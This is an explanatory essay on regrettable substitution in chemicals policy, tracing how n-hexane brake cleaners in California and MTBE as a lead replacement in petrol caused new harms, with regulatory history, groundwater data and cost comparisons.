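# Regrettable substitution: when the replacement for a banned hazard creates a new one

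## What counts as a regrettable substitution

A regrettable substitution is the replacement of a known hazard with something that later turns out to do serious harm of its own. The term comes from chemicals policy. Typically, evidence builds up against a substance, a government restricts it or customers turn against it, and manufacturers switch to the most similar substance that does the same job. That replacement has often been studied much less than the original. Some substitutions go well, and those that go badly differ in what people knew when they chose the replacement, whether it was worse than the original, and whether they had a better option.

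### Brake cleaner in California

Car mechanics clean brakes with solvent sprayed from a can. In California in the 1990s, some of these sprays contained chlorinated solvents, mainly perchloroethylene (the dry-cleaning fluid), which state health scientists regarded as a potential human carcinogen. The rest were non-chlorinated, and many of those contained hexane, a petroleum solvent. Commercial hexane is a mixture containing 20 to 80 per cent n-hexane, a form that researchers had known since 1964 to damage nerves.

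Lichterman, Brown-Williams and colleagues (2010), in *Preventing Toxic Exposures*, describe Luis, a mechanic in his twenties who used up to nine cans of brake cleaner a day for nearly two years. The cleaner was 50 to 60 per cent n-hexane. His hands and feet began to tingle and go numb, and over the following months the symptoms spread up his arms and legs and into his torso. His doctor reported the case to the state health department, whose investigators studied a large dealership, surveyed neurologists and quickly found two similar cases. The federal case report, *n-Hexane-related peripheral neuropathy among automotive technicians* (2001), also gives a total of three cases, one in detail and two in summary. Doctors already knew the condition from printing plants, sandal shops and furniture factories, but nobody had reported it in car repair.

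Wilson, Hammond and colleagues (2007), in *Worker Exposure to Volatile Organic Compounds in the Vehicle Repair Industry*, trace the switch to air-quality rules that "inadvertently created a market" for hexane cleaners from 1990 and for blends of hexane and acetone from 1997. The first date fits the California Air Resources Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons for the Proposed Airborne Toxic Control Measure*, which puts the first broad limits on smog-forming vapours from consumer products in October 1990. California's later ban on perchloroethylene and two other chlorinated solvents in car-care products came too late to explain the poisonings, which date from 1999 and 2000. According to the Board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking*, the Board approved the ban on 27 April 2000, it applied to cans made after 30 June 2001, and repair shops could go on using old stock until the end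 of 2002.

Between 1990 and 2002, hexane products made up 30 to 65 per cent of California's sales of non-chlorinated brake sprays. In fiscal year 2000, customers bought an estimated 3.7 million cans that combined hexane with acetone. The liver turns n-hexane into 2,5-hexanedione, the compound that damages the nerves, and animal studies suggest that acetone makes this damage more severe and longer lasting.

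The problem existed before the ban of 2000, but the ban could have made it worse. Industry groups told the Board that non-chlorinated sprays would cause fires, more smog and brake failures. None of the 37 numbered comments mentioned hexane, and neither did the Board staff's replies. Wilson (2001) warned in *Environmental Regulations and Occupational Hazards in the Automotive Repair Industry* that hexane was a possible substitute in the 5,000 shops that still used the chlorinated products.

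A better option, water-based cleaning, was already on the market. In the Board's own survey, about 44 per cent of the shops that did brake work used water-based units. In trials sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency, shops that switched from aerosols to water-based systems cut their operating costs by 19 to 83 per cent. The state health department also recommended water-based cleaners in its June 2001 advisory to mechanics.

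### How bad the replacement has to be

Most people would call the hexane case a regrettable substitution, but published definitions of the term differ. The Food Packaging Forum's *Regrettable substitution & the precautionary principle* first defines it fairly strictly, as manufacturers replacing a substance with a known hazard with one whose hazard is not yet known and which may be "just as (or more) hazardous". A paragraph later, the same article requires only that the replacement also prove hazardous. The environmental chemist Sweetman (2020), in *A Grand Challenge for Environmental Organic Chemistry*, uses a different test, under which a substitution could count as regrettable if it inevitably leads regulators to start scrutinising the substitute.

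The strict definition fits n-hexane poorly. Showing that n-hexane was at least as bad as perchloroethylene would mean weighing nerve damage in a few mechanics against a raised chance of cancer among people who live near garages, and these harms have no common unit. N-hexane also fails the "not yet known" half of the definition outright, since its toxicity had been public for 26 years when the cleaners came on the market. It meets Sweetman's test because the state issued a health advisory, but that test measures regulators' attention. It would miss a harmful replacement that no agency had looked at and include a harmless one under investigation. However, Sweetman has in mind replacements that closely resemble the original, and for those scrutiny is a reasonable proxy for harm.

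The looser definition works best if it also requires the replacement's harm to be serious, though the harm can be of any kind. Requiring only that the replacement be "hazardous" would include too many chemicals. Sweetman cites an official estimate that 62 per cent of the chemicals consumed in Europe in 2016, by volume, had some property hazardous to health. Whether the replacement was worse than the original is a separate question that has to be answered case by case. MTBE, the petrol additive that replaced lead and then got into groundwater, counts as a regrettable substitution whether or not it was worse than lead.

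### Three patterns

Often the replacement is a close chemical relative and does the same harm. Manufacturers have good reasons to pick a relative, since it may work in the existing process without a redesign. But a molecule similar enough to do the same job may well have the same effect in the body. The usual example is bisphenol A, a plastics ingredient that many makers of "BPA-free" products replaced with bisphenol S. Governments also restricted PBDEs, a family of brominated flame retardants, under the Stockholm Convention, the global treaty on long-lived pollutants. Some manufacturers replaced them with decabromodiphenyl ethane, whose structure is very close to that of a restricted PBDE.

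A chemically similar replacement is not always regrettable, though. In 1964 detergent makers began to replace branched alkylbenzene sulfonates, a group of cleaning agents, with linear versions of nearly the same molecule. The linear ones biodegrade readily, and Sweetman counts the change as a clear success.

In other cases the replacement causes a different kind of harm. N-hexane, for example, replaced perchloroethylene because of concerns about cancer, but it damaged people's nerves. This pattern is harder to catch because people naturally check a replacement for the original's known hazard. A chlorine-free solvent will always pass a test for chlorinated carcinogens, even if it damages nerves.

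A substitution can also move the harm to other people or another place. The Board wrote its 2000 rule to protect soil, water and people who lived or worked near repair shops, not the workers who used the products. Lichterman and colleagues point out that workers have little say in which products they use and much higher exposure over a working life, so a rule based only on the risk to neighbours can leave workers worse off. Harm can also move between air and water. In November 1996 the Board exempted perchloroethylene from its smog limits, which let manufacturers reformulate with it. By 2000 its use in engine degreasers had risen significantly, and water agencies were blaming those degreasers for rising levels of it at sewage works.

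These patterns overlap. The mechanics suffered a different harm from the one the regulators feared, and they were not the people the regulators had set out to protect.

### Hazard, risk, persistence and mobility

Hazard is the capacity to do harm, and risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm at the exposure people actually get. A bottle of bleach is equally hazardous in a locked cupboard or open on the floor next to a toddler, but the risk is much greater on the floor.

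There is the same gap for n-hexane. Wilson and colleagues watched 36 technicians at work in ten repair shops and measured the air that nine of them breathed. No one wore a respirator, the latex gloves did little to keep solvent off the skin, and the shops used brake cleaner for every sort of cleaning. Even so, the air during a job contained an average of 36 milligrams of commercial hexane per cubic metre, about half of it n-hexane. That amount of n-hexane is roughly a tenth of the full-shift workplace limit of 180 given in the California Department of Health Services' *n-Hexane use in Vehicle Repair*. Luis used nine cans a day of a stronger product, so his exposure was not comparable.

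A much larger study, *Hexane exposure and persistent peripheral neuropathy in automotive technicians*, later tested 830 mechanics in the San Francisco Bay Area and found only limited evidence that past solvent exposure had left lasting nerve damage. This is only partly reassuring, because the nerves may have healed before testing, the exposure estimates may have been off, and the mechanics with the worst symptoms may have already left the trade. The three confirmed cases are best treated as a minimum, since the search for them covered only one dealership and cases neurologists happened to notice. Still, the risk appears to have been low for a typical mechanic, though it was high for a heavy user.

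Regulators disagree over whether to act on hazard or risk. Some rules screen substances by hazardous properties alone, while others require a risk assessment, which takes more knowledge of how people use the substance and where it ends up. A hazard screen would have flagged n-hexane immediately. A risk assessment might have missed it if the assessor had assumed the user was a car owner with one can rather than a professional with nine.

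A persistent substance breaks down slowly in the environment, so exposure continues after use stops. A mobile substance travels easily with water through soil and into groundwater. A glass marble lost in a garden is persistent but not mobile, because it will still be there in a hundred years, more or less where it fell. Spilt sugar is mobile but not persistent, because rain carries it into the soil and microbes soon eat it. Road salt is both. It washes off the road and can reach wells, and nothing in the soil breaks it down.

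These two properties determine how hard a mistake is to undo. The body gets rid of n-hexane fairly quickly, in breath and urine, so a mechanic who stopped using the spray stopped being exposed, even if his nerves took months to recover. Banning a substance that behaves like road salt cuts off the supply, but whatever is already in the ground persists and keeps moving. A replacement can look safe in a toxicity test and still cause this problem, because the test does not measure where the substance goes or how long it lasts.

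### A bad outcome and a careless choice

Arguments about these cases often confuse whether a substitution turned out badly with whether the people who made it were careless. People can research a replacement well and still choose a harmful one, or choose recklessly and have it turn out fine. Their choice should be judged by what they knew or could easily have found out at the time.

The companies that put n-hexane in brake cleaner could have learned of its effect on nerves from the published literature, which also described outbreaks among workers in several industries. US law did not push them to look, since the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 did not require producers to generate or disclose safety information on their chemicals (Wilson, Chia and Ehlers, 2006, *Green Chemistry in California*). That might excuse a company whose ingredient nobody had tested, but scientists had already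 tested n-hexane.

The Air Resources Board is a harder case. When it set limits on vapours in 1990 and left the choice of solvent to manufacturers, no mechanic had yet received a diagnosis. By the time of its vote in April 2000, it was much better informed. Its staff had visited 137 repair shops, consulted the state's workplace safety agency, and asked manufacturers for the formulations of both their chlorinated and non-chlorinated brake cleaners. The replies covered about 90 per cent of sales. The staff did consider workers, but as people the ban would spare from chlorinated fumes. In the Board's defence, news of the sick mechanics was only starting to circulate. Wilson, Israel and colleagues (2000) presented two cases, in *Peripheral neuropathy and n-hexane exposure among automotive mechanics*, at a public-health conference that November, seven months after the vote. It seems fairest to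 say that the necessary knowledge existed in separate places and nobody was responsible for combining it.

### The Late Lessons reports

The best-known attempt to establish what people knew about many different hazards, and when, is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Specialists wrote its fourteen case studies, which cover hazards including asbestos, radiation and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The Agency, a European Union body that supplies information for environmental policy, asked each specialist to date the early warnings, analyse how people used or ignored them, and describe the costs and benefits that followed. An editorial team under Poul Harremoës then condensed the specialists' conclusions into twelve lessons.

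A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added cases such as lead in petrol, bisphenol A and the biocides in ship paint. Its editors chose the topics on advice from an advisory board, members of the Agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an international academy of occupational and environmental health. They looked for authors who had already studied their case extensively, gave them all the same seven questions to structure their chapters, and sent the chapters out for peer review.

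This way of choosing cases limits what the two volumes can prove. Most of the histories are what the Agency calls false negatives, in which warnings existed and no one acted, and the editors picked them because they were instructive. They are good evidence of how a failure unfolds, but they cannot show how often replacements fail, because nobody drew up a matching list of the ones that worked. The 2013 volume also examines the opposite error, regulation that later proved unnecessary, and reports that such cases are few.

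Several of the twelve lessons apply to brake cleaner. The fifth is that regulators should take account of real-world conditions, which in a repair shop would have included the latex gloves and the nine cans a day. The seventh, which is the most relevant to substitution, is that decision-makers should evaluate a range of ways to meet a need alongside the proposed option. One of the fourteen original cases, by Harremoës and Martin Krayer von Krauss, is about MTBE, the additive that replaced lead in petrol.

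## The choice of MTBE to replace lead in petrol, 1921 to 1990

MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether) is a liquid that refiners made from methanol and isobutylene, a by-product of oil refining. From the 1970s they blended it into petrol to stop engines from knocking, as lead had done for half a century. In the 1990s it turned up in drinking-water wells across the United States. Refiners chose MTBE themselves at first, and US law later required an ingredient of its type in some petrol, so there are two decisions to judge.

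### Knock, octane and lead

In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, a spark lights it, and a flame spreads across the cylinder. Knock happens when part of the mixture explodes on its own before the flame reaches it. The engine rattles and loses power, and heavy knock can wreck it. Higher compression gets more work out of the same fuel but also makes knock more likely. A fuel's octane number measures how well it resists knock. Petrol rated 95 knocks like a blend of 95 per cent iso-octane, which resists knock well, and 5 per cent heptane, which knocks very easily.

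In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist who later invented CFCs, found that tetraethyl lead stopped knock. The compound is a lead atom with four small hydrocarbon groups attached. It breaks down in the heat of the cylinder, and the usual explanation is that the lead then forms fine oxide particles, which interrupt the chain reactions that cause knock. About a gram of lead per litre of petrol was more than enough, and the lead left the engine through the exhaust.

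According to Needleman and Gee (2013), in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, experts at the time judged an alcohol additive to be as effective as lead and cleaner, but ethanol promised General Motors and its partners much less profit. In 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked the company about health effects, Midgley replied that it had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". In the autumn of 1924 five workers who made the lead additive at a plant in New Jersey died within about a week. Leaded petrol went on sale around the world anyway, and at its peak in the mid-1970s it put about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in both the US and Europe.

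Governments eventually had two reasons to remove lead from petrol. Lead damages children's developing brains, apparently at any dose, and it disables catalytic converters by coating the metal surface that cleans exhaust gases. The US Congress set exhaust limits in 1970, assuming that carmakers would fit converters, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to phase lead out in the early 1970s to protect both the converters and public health.

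Congress had considered bad substitutes. McGarity's (2004) legal history of the additive, *MTBE*, quotes a clause that let the EPA ban a fuel additive on health grounds only after finding that the ban would not lead to a substitute with equally or more dangerous emissions. The clause covered only air emissions. The EPA expected refiners to make up the lost octane with more aromatics, hydrocarbons such as benzene and toluene, which it judged less dangerous than lead. McGarity finds no sign in the published rules that the EPA or the refiners considered soil or groundwater. That omission was reasonable at the time, because US refiners had not yet thought of using MTBE, and a different mix of the usual hydrocarbons would have left the danger from a leaking tank about the same.

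### Why refiners chose MTBE

US refiners first turned to a manganese additive called MMT, which went into about half of all unleaded petrol. In September 1978 the EPA ordered them to stop using it because it interfered with catalytic converters. By then refiners in Europe had found that MTBE, which had been produced commercially there since 1973, raised octane considerably.

A 1977 law required a waiver for any new additive of this kind. In December 1978 the EPA rejected one company's application for MTBE because it contained too little data on catalysts. In February 1979 the agency approved another from the oil company ARCO, for blends of up to 7 per cent. The EPA had to grant a waiver if the applicant showed that the fuel would not damage emission controls, and nobody had to assess its effect on water.

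MTBE suited refiners well. In *MTBE in petrol as a substitute for lead*, a chapter in the first Late Lessons report, Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës (2001) explain that it was cheap and easy to produce at the refinery, blended into petrol without separating, and could travel through existing pipelines. Erdal (2004), in *Gasoline Additives and Public Health*, adds that it has a high octane rating and a low vapour pressure, so it does not evaporate too readily.

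Unlike lead, MTBE raises octane by being a high-octane fuel itself, so refiners had to add far more of it than they did of lead. A litre of petrol with 7 per cent MTBE contains about 50 grams of the chemical, whereas a litre of leaded petrol contained a gram or so of lead.

The alternatives all had drawbacks. The groundwater column below relies partly on research from the 1990s, which refiners did not have in 1979.

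| Option | Drawback | Behaviour in groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Ethanol | Separates from petrol when it meets water in pipelines, so it has to travel separately; raises evaporation; takes a lot of farmland | Moves about as fast as MTBE, but microbes break it down easily |
| Other ethers (ETBE, TAME, DIPE) | Cost more to make than MTBE | Few data, but probably similar to MTBE |
| More aromatics | Refineries had to run hotter and at higher pressure, which cost money and energy; benzene causes cancer and xylene adds to smog | Move more slowly than MTBE and break down more easily |
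| Alkylates and other branched hydrocarbons | Required major investment in refineries | Dissolve less than MTBE and behave more like aromatics |

Refiners could also have supplied lower-octane petrol for redesigned engines, as the EPA originally hoped, but lower compression wastes fuel, which was unattractive in the decade of the oil embargo.

McGarity also seems mistaken in dismissing ethanol as a way to raise octane because it is so volatile. Ethanol's octane rating is well above that of ordinary petrol, and experts in the 1920s rated alcohol as highly as lead. Its real handicap was that it was difficult to transport by pipeline.

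Alkylates, which refiners could already make, were probably the safest choice for groundwater. In 2000 the EPA concluded that the extra amount needed to replace MTBE as an octane booster in conventional petrol would not seriously threaten drinking water. But alkylates were expensive, and in 1979 nobody had put a price on the risk they would have avoided. This is not an argument for keeping lead. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës have "no doubt" that MTBE was better than lead, and McGarity agrees that the world is no worse off without lead.

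### European rules

European law allowed MTBE in petrol but did not require it. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/536/EEC* (1985) was mainly meant to save crude oil, though its preamble also mentions making up for lost lead. It covered oxygenates, which are oxygen-containing alcohols and ethers that can replace part of the petrol, and its annex listed MTBE among them. Member states could not "prevent, restrict or discourage" the sale of petrol because of its oxygenate content if it stayed within set limits. These were 10 per cent by volume for ethers such as MTBE, 5 per cent for ethanol and 3 per cent for methanol, with mixtures limited to 2.5 per cent oxygen by weight.

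Countries could allow more than this, but petrol with over 15 per cent ethers, or with a mixture of oxygenates containing over 3.7 per cent oxygen, had to carry a label at the pump. (The directive's table puts the level that states had to accept at 10 per cent, not the 15 per cent given by Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës.) The preamble states, without citing evidence, that these blends carried no health or environmental risks "significantly different" from those of ordinary petrol.

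Other rules also favoured MTBE. From October 1989, petrol could contain no more than 5 per cent benzene, and premium unleaded had to reach an octane rating of 95 (Institute for European Environmental Policy [IEEP], 2022). Refiners could therefore no longer simply add benzene to raise the octane rating.

MTBE was also exempt from the European Community's main check on new chemicals. Under a directive of September 1979, before selling a new substance, a company had to notify a member state and supply data on its properties, with more data required for larger volumes. Persistence was one of the properties that could lead to a substance being classified as dangerous to the environment. But the directive exempted any substance on the Community market in the ten years before 18 September 1981. MTBE had been on sale since the 1970s, so it counted as an "existing substance".

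The exemption covered any substance that had been sold before the cut-off date, in any quantity. Most European countries began adding MTBE to petrol only in the mid-1980s, after that date, so the exemption covered a use that had barely started. Regulators could hardly have demanded files on every old chemical at once, but they could have asked for one whenever production of an old chemical rose steeply. Rules for reviewing existing substances came only in 1993, and a draft assessment of MTBE was not ready until the end of 2000.

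It is harder to say whether notification would have changed anything. Regulators would probably have learned from the data that MTBE breaks down slowly, which could have led to a warning classification, but not necessarily to a ban.

### The US oxygen requirement

The U.S. Congress went further than Europe in the *Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, which required oxygen in some petrol. Extra oxygen helps fuel burn completely, so the engine emits less carbon monoxide. Two clauses set the requirements, without naming MTBE. Cities with a carbon monoxide problem had to sell petrol with at least 2.7 per cent oxygen by weight in winter, in most cases from November 1992. From January 1995 the areas with the worst ozone smog had to sell "reformulated" petrol with at least 2.0 per cent oxygen all year.

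The percentages refer to oxygen, so the amount of additive needed depends on its oxygen content. MTBE is about 18 per cent oxygen by weight. A refiner therefore needed roughly 15 per cent MTBE to reach the winter level (2.7 divided by 0.18) and 11 per cent for reformulated petrol. Ethanol is about 35 per cent oxygen, so about half as much would do.

The Act's supporters seem to have expected ethanol to benefit most. Oil & Gas Journal's *Senate Passes Clean Air Act Amendments* called ethanol the leading candidate to supply the oxygen, and backers of the Senate amendment said it would more than double the ethanol market. They also knew of MTBE, which one of the sponsors named on the Senate floor alongside ethanol and ETBE. The oil industry opposed any mandate, but once one was in place, it mostly chose MTBE, which it could make itself and send by pipeline. By 2000 about 87 per cent of reformulated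 petrol contained MTBE.

The Act also limited aromatics, MTBE's main rival as a source of octane. Its formula for reformulated petrol capped aromatics at 25 per cent and benzene at 1 per cent, while typical summer petrol in 1990 contained 32 per cent aromatics and about 1.5 per cent benzene. Refiners had to replace the lost octane. An industry analysis, *U.S. Clean Air Act expands role for oxygenates*, concluded that the oxygen rule and the loss of aromatics would together affect the design of all petrol blends.

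The United States used about 1.37 billion pounds (620,000 tonnes) of MTBE in 1984, before the federal oxygen rules, and produced about 8 million tonnes in 1995. McGarity points out that demand was already rising rapidly before the Act. ARCO launched a cleaner petrol containing MTBE in August 1989, Shell followed in April 1990, and a trade magazine was calling MTBE the world's fastest-growing chemical eight months before the Act became law. He suggests that the same wells might have been contaminated without the Act.

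This seems to give the Act too much credit. ARCO's petrol contained only 1 per cent oxygen, half the level later required in reformulated petrol, and ARCO developed it partly because it feared that California would switch to methanol. Around the end of the 1990s, ordinary American petrol contained 2 to 3 per cent MTBE, close to the European average of 2.1 per cent, while American reformulated petrol averaged around 11 per cent. By then, less than 5 per cent of all MTBE was added to petrol just to raise octane. Refiners chose MTBE to replace lead, but most of the later volume was due to the oxygen rules.

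The federal mandate required oxygen in petrol, but Exxon Mobil chose to use MTBE, and this difference also mattered in court. In *Exxon v. City of New York*, its petition to the US Supreme Court, the company objected that an award of 104 million dollars over contaminated wells punished it for complying with the mandate. An appeals court had already held that the Clean Air Act did not block such claims under state law, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Exxon Mobil Corp. et al. v. City of New York*.

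### What people could have known

Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës conclude that competent chemists and microbiologists could have anticipated that MTBE might persist in groundwater, though they found no document in which anyone did. A 1954 paper reported that ethers, the family MTBE belongs to, biodegrade very slowly in water. By 1960 this was in a textbook for sanitary engineers, along with information on taste and odour. During the 1960s foaming rivers and the book *Silent Spring* made persistence a public issue, first with detergents and pesticides. The detergent industry and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed tests of how fast detergents break down, and in 1978 and 1979 an OECD group began to extend these to chemicals in general.

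Hindsight makes it easy to pick out the few publications that pointed to the problem with MTBE and ignore the rest. A fairer test is to ask what a chemist in 1979 would have had to put together to foresee it: that MTBE broke down slowly, dissolved in water and moved with it, leaked from storage tanks, and spoiled water in tiny amounts. Any one of these facts alone would have been easy to dismiss.

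The evidence on slow breakdown concerned ethers in general, so it was a reason to test MTBE rather than proof. The molecule's shape was another hint, because MTBE has a branched carbon group and branching had made the old detergents persist. Its solubility was easy to check. *Environmental Behavior and Fate of Methyl tert-Butyl Ether (MTBE)*, by Squillace, Pankow and colleagues, reports that petrol containing 10 per cent MTBE releases about 5,000 milligrams of it into each litre of water, compared with a total of about 120 milligrams for the hydrocarbons in ordinary petrol. Oil companies also knew about the leaks. An Exxon study had called them a growing concern in 1973, and the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, set up three task forces on the subject in the mid-1970s. MTBE's foul taste and smell were also known.

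So the facts were available, and large oil companies, unlike the regulators in the brake-cleaner case, could have combined them. McGarity goes further and writes that the companies' marketing departments were "undoubtedly connecting the dots" when they adopted MTBE, but his evidence is weak. He cites a memo in which an Exxon engineer warned about MTBE in groundwater, but it dates from April 1985. He also quotes an ARCO engineer who said that any chemical engineer would know MTBE could reach water, but that was in testimony for a much later lawsuit, and hindsight could easily have shaped the claim.

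Knowing that MTBE was persistent might not have been enough to prevent its use. In 1990 Erik Arvin, a Danish professor, told Denmark's environment agency that MTBE appeared to be both mobile and persistent in groundwater. The agency did not see a problem, because it seldom found petrol components in groundwater and thought that tanks rarely leaked. Since officials dismissed a direct warning in 1990, it is uncertain whether an inference from a textbook would have stopped MTBE in 1979. The evidence supports only the conclusions that a modest laboratory test would have revealed the slow breakdown, and that there was a strong case for running one on a chemical that would go into millions of fuel tanks.

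The 1980s require much less guesswork. US companies had been using MTBE for less than a year when it showed up in major petrol leaks in New Jersey and Maryland. In October 1981 an American Petroleum Institute committee recommended testing it in drinking water, according to its minutes, but the industry never did. In August 1984 another of the Institute's committees heard that oxygenates were of "increasing concern", partly because of groundwater contamination. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës date the first published warnings of persistence based on experiments to 1990, but a public warning about groundwater came earlier, in a 1986 conference paper listed by Squillace and colleagues and entitled "MTBE as a ground water contaminant".

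Most of the internal documents come from McGarity, who took them largely from the files of a lawsuit against oil companies and thanks a law firm for help gathering information. The selection may well be one-sided, but hindsight about the 1990s could not have influenced a memo written in 1984.

In 1986, when federal officials were considering whether to order more tests of MTBE, ARCO assured them that losses from leaking tanks would be "extremely small". At a meeting that December, the EPA's project manager raised groundwater contamination as a concern and said that about 30 per cent of more than 700,000 underground petroleum tanks leaked. Nevertheless, the testing agreement that the EPA reached with five oil companies in 1988 covered mainly the effects of breathing MTBE. It required no environmental tests and very little testing of the effects of swallowing it.

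The 1990 decision is therefore much harder to defend than the 1979 one. Congress instructed the EPA to consider environmental effects beyond air quality when writing the rules for reformulated petrol, so the law allowed the agency to consider groundwater. But McGarity found no mention of MTBE's effects on groundwater in the House or Senate debates.

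## MTBE in groundwater and its withdrawal, 1990 to the present

About two weeks before the Clean Air Act Amendments became law in November 1990, scientists at a conference in Houston presented evidence that MTBE moves through the ground about as fast as groundwater. The American Petroleum Institute co-published the proceedings. Also in 1990, Erik Arvin and a colleague published laboratory results on how MTBE breaks down, and Arvin warned Danish officials, who set the warning aside. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës find that regulators in the United States and Denmark did not act on these first results until field data arrived in 1996.

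McGarity reports that Shell considered replacing the tanks at the stations that would sell its MTBE petrol, which it launched in April 1990. The company decided that the risk to groundwater was "manageable" with the existing tanks.

### How a leaking tank taints a well

Until the end of the 1960s, American service stations almost always buried bare steel tanks, which rust through in corrosive soil. Petrol leaks out and sinks to the water table, where it floats because it is lighter than water. Groundwater flowing underneath then dissolves the petrol's soluble components and carries them away.

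Contamination from ordinary petrol usually stops spreading fairly close to the leaking tank, because the hydrocarbons dissolve poorly in water and cling to soil, and microbes break them down. The EPA and the oil industry had therefore developed an approach to leaks that relied mainly on monitoring the site while natural processes removed the contamination.

Pure MTBE dissolves in water up to about 50,000 milligrams per litre, although the *Substance Evaluation Conclusion* (2021) by ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health, gives 41,800. In a mixture it dissolves roughly in proportion to its share, so water in contact with petrol containing 10 per cent MTBE ends up with about 5,000 milligrams per litre. Very little of the dissolved MTBE sticks to soil. Microbes also break it down slowly. ANSES lists three standard laboratory tests in which they broke down none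 of it in 28 days, 1.8 per cent in 28 days and 9 per cent in seven days. A substance must usually reach 60 per cent in 28 days to be classed as readily biodegradable.

People can also smell it at very low concentrations. Californian officials put the threshold as low as 5 micrograms per litre, while a Danish estimate was 180. The Californian figure allows a simple calculation:

- 5,000 milligrams per litre is 5,000,000 micrograms per litre.
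- 5,000,000 divided by 5 is 1,000,000.

One litre of water that has been in contact with the leaked petrol can therefore make about a million litres of clean water smell, or about 28,000 litres using the Danish threshold. A litre of American reformulated petrol, at 11 per cent MTBE, contains about 80 grams of the chemical, enough in principle to taint 16 million litres of water, or more than six Olympic swimming pools.

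These are upper limits, because a plume never mixes evenly and some of the MTBE evaporates or breaks down on the way. But small spills still did a lot of damage. In Standish, Maine, MTBE from petrol spilled in a single car accident travelled through more than 700 metres of fractured rock and into more than 20 household wells.

### What the sampling found

In 1993 and 1994, before year-round reformulated petrol went on sale, the US Geological Survey sampled shallow groundwater in eight urban areas. MTBE was the second most common of the volatile chemicals it looked for. The results, published in 1996, turned MTBE from a specialist concern into a national one.

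Estimates of how much drinking water, as opposed to shallow urban groundwater, was affected varied widely. In 1999 an expert panel appointed by the EPA reported detectable MTBE in 5 to 10 per cent of community supplies in areas of heavy MTBE use. Maryland found it in 100 of the more than 1,200 water systems it tested. The oil industry preferred a figure from California, where monitoring had found measurable levels in only 1.9 per cent of public systems. These figures can all be right, because the panel counted only areas of heavy use and the industry's figure covered a whole state. None of them measures how many systems had enough MTBE for people to smell it.

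Santa Monica, California, detected MTBE in a drinking-water well in late 1995. Levels rose sharply over the following months, and by June 1996 the city had begun shutting wells down. Investigators identified about ten possible sources within a kilometre of the well field. They later found that another leaking tank had contaminated the city's second well field, which draws on a separate aquifer. Santa Monica lost 71 per cent of its local supply and had to buy about half of its water, which cost 3.5 million dollars a year. A group of oil companies later tentatively agreed to pay the city 30 million dollars in damages and more than 200 million for a treatment plant. In another case, over Lake Tahoe's water supply, a jury found several companies liable, and they settled for 69 million dollars.

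### Does MTBE cause cancer?

MTBE undisputedly spoils the taste and smell of water, but whether it harms health is still disputed. Nobody ran comprehensive cancer studies on MTBE until the 1990s, when it was already one of the most heavily produced organic chemicals in the United States. In those studies, rats that breathed it developed kidney and testicular tumours, and mice developed liver tumours. When researchers gave it to rats by mouth, the females had more lymphomas and leukaemias and the males had more testicular tumours.

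Critics objected that most of the tumours appeared at very high doses that also poisoned the animals, and that the study of rats dosed by mouth had flaws in its conduct and reporting. They also argued that some of the kidney tumours may have depended on a protein that male rats have and humans lack, though the data met only some of the criteria for blaming that protein alone. MTBE also does not seem to damage DNA in living animals, which suggests there is a dose below which it causes no tumours.

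Expert bodies disagreed on whether MTBE causes cancer. In 1998 the scientific advisers to the US National Toxicology Program voted 6 to 5 against listing it as a likely human carcinogen. The following year the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, called it "not classifiable", and in November 2000 a European working group decided against labelling it a carcinogen. The University of California and the EPA gave more weight to the animal results. California later based its health goal for MTBE in drinking water on cancer, according to *Analysis of gasoline-related pollutant exposures and risks in California*, while the EPA based its advisory level of 20 to 40 micrograms per litre on taste and smell.

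In March 2025 IARC (2025) moved MTBE up to "possibly carcinogenic to humans". Its working group relied on three studies run to good laboratory standards, which together found more tumours in both sexes of rats and mice. It judged the evidence from humans inadequate and the evidence on how MTBE might cause cancer limited. The full evaluation, IARC's *Automotive Gasoline and Some Oxygenated Gasoline Additives* (2026), keeps that classification. *Systematic evaluation of the evidence base on methyl tert-butyl ether*, by Borghoff, Rivera and colleagues, reviews the animal and mechanistic evidence and concludes that it supports "a lack of concern" for humans. Most of them work for consultancies and one works for LyondellBasell, a chemical company. That is a reason to read the review carefully, but it is fair to ask its central question, whether the tumours in rodents arise in a way that could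 also happen in people.

The two conclusions differ less than they seem to. IARC grades the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer at some dose and does not estimate the risk from drinking contaminated water. In the same evaluation it classed petrol as a proven human carcinogen, so MTBE is probably not the main concern for a garage attendant breathing the fumes. The oil industry has argued that MTBE's smell protects people because they refuse the water long before it could harm them. This argument is plausible for a city supply but weaker for a household with its own well, where people can get used to the taste and drink the water for years.

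### The 1998 California study

California's legislature asked the University of California to assess MTBE, and as part of that work Arturo Keller and colleagues compared its costs and benefits with those of the alternatives. They looked at petrol with MTBE, petrol with ethanol, and petrol with no oxygenates, in which toluene or iso-octane supplied the octane. The baseline was the conventional petrol sold before reformulated petrol came in. All three options cleaned the air by about the same amount, and the benefit was small. These were the main figures for MTBE:

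| Item | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Benefit from cleaner air | 14 to 78 |
| Cost of treating water | 340 to 1,480 |
| Direct cost to motorists | 435 to 1,055 |
| Lost boating, if the state closed reservoirs to motorboats to keep MTBE out | 160 to 200 |

Petrol without oxygenates met the air-quality goals at the lowest cost, followed by petrol with ethanol. Petrol with MTBE cost the most, mainly because it contaminated groundwater.

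The treatment cost was the most disputed number. The team assumed that waterworks would use activated carbon to bring MTBE below 5 micrograms per litre, a much stricter limit than the EPA advised. Cheaper methods were also possible. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës mention Arvin's then unpublished results, which suggested that microbes in waterworks' ordinary sand filters might break MTBE down. If the industry was right that few supplies were affected, there would also be less water to treat.

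However, MTBE's costs would have exceeded its benefits even if treatment had cost nothing. The other two items would still have come to at least 595 million dollars a year, against benefits of at most 78 million. Cheaper treatment could still have changed how MTBE ranked against ethanol.

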